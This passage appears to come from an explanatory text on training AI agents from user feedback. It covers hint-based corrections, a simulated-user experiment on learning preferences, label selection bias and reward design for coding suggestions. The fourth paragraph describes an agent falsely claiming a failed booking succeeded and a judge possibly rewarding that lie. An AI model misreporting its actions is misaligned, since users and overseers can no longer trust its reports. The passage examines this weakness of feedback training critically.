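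A user's message can also correct the agent, for example by saying that it should have checked a file first. The judge turns this into a short hint, and the software adds the hint to the original prompt. The software then compares the probabilities of the most likely tokens with and without the hint, at each position in the reply the agent has already written. Training moves the agent towards the probabilities it had with the hint. A single correction can therefore affect some tokens much more than others, whereas a thumbs-down counts against the whole reply.

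Wang and colleagues tested this with three simulated users. A student wanted help with homework that didn't look as if AI had written it, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many conversations it took before the agent's first reply met a user's preferences three times in a row. When one 4-billion-parameter model served all three users, combining labels with hints took an average of 10.3 conversations. Labels alone took 14.1, and hints alone took 29.7. Two systems that store information about the user instead of retraining the model took 14.5 and 14.9.

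With a separate model for each user, the combined method lost its lead, at 15.0 conversations compared with 15.1 for both memory systems. The preferences were also simple. The student objected to features such as bold text and numbered lists, and the teaching assistant rejected any grading shorter than 100 tokens. The experiment shows that an agent can pick up a style quickly from ordinary messages, but not that its homework answers or grading became more accurate, or that real users would express their preferences as clearly.

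Labels drawn from the next message have their own selection bias. A satisfied user may leave, so the final reply gets no label. A confused user is more likely to write again and produce a −1. Users can also thank an agent for something it hasn't done, as in the failed bookings that Williams and colleagues simulated. A judge that sees only the agent's claim and the user's thanks could label the lie +1, even if it had labelled the failed tool call −1 one step earlier.

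Coding assistants can collect a more concrete label, because programmers accept or reject the code they suggest. The assistant can also choose to suggest nothing, so the reward affects how often it interrupts. If an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one costs 2 and silence earns 0, a suggestion with a probability *p* of acceptance has an expected reward of

3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2.

The assistant should therefore make a suggestion only when *p* is above 40%. Increasing the penalty for rejection to 3 would raise the threshold to 50%. But acceptance shows only that the code looked useful when the programmer read it. A company could measure quality better by checking whether the code was still in use a week later, but by then the programmer might have changed it for reasons unrelated to the suggestion.
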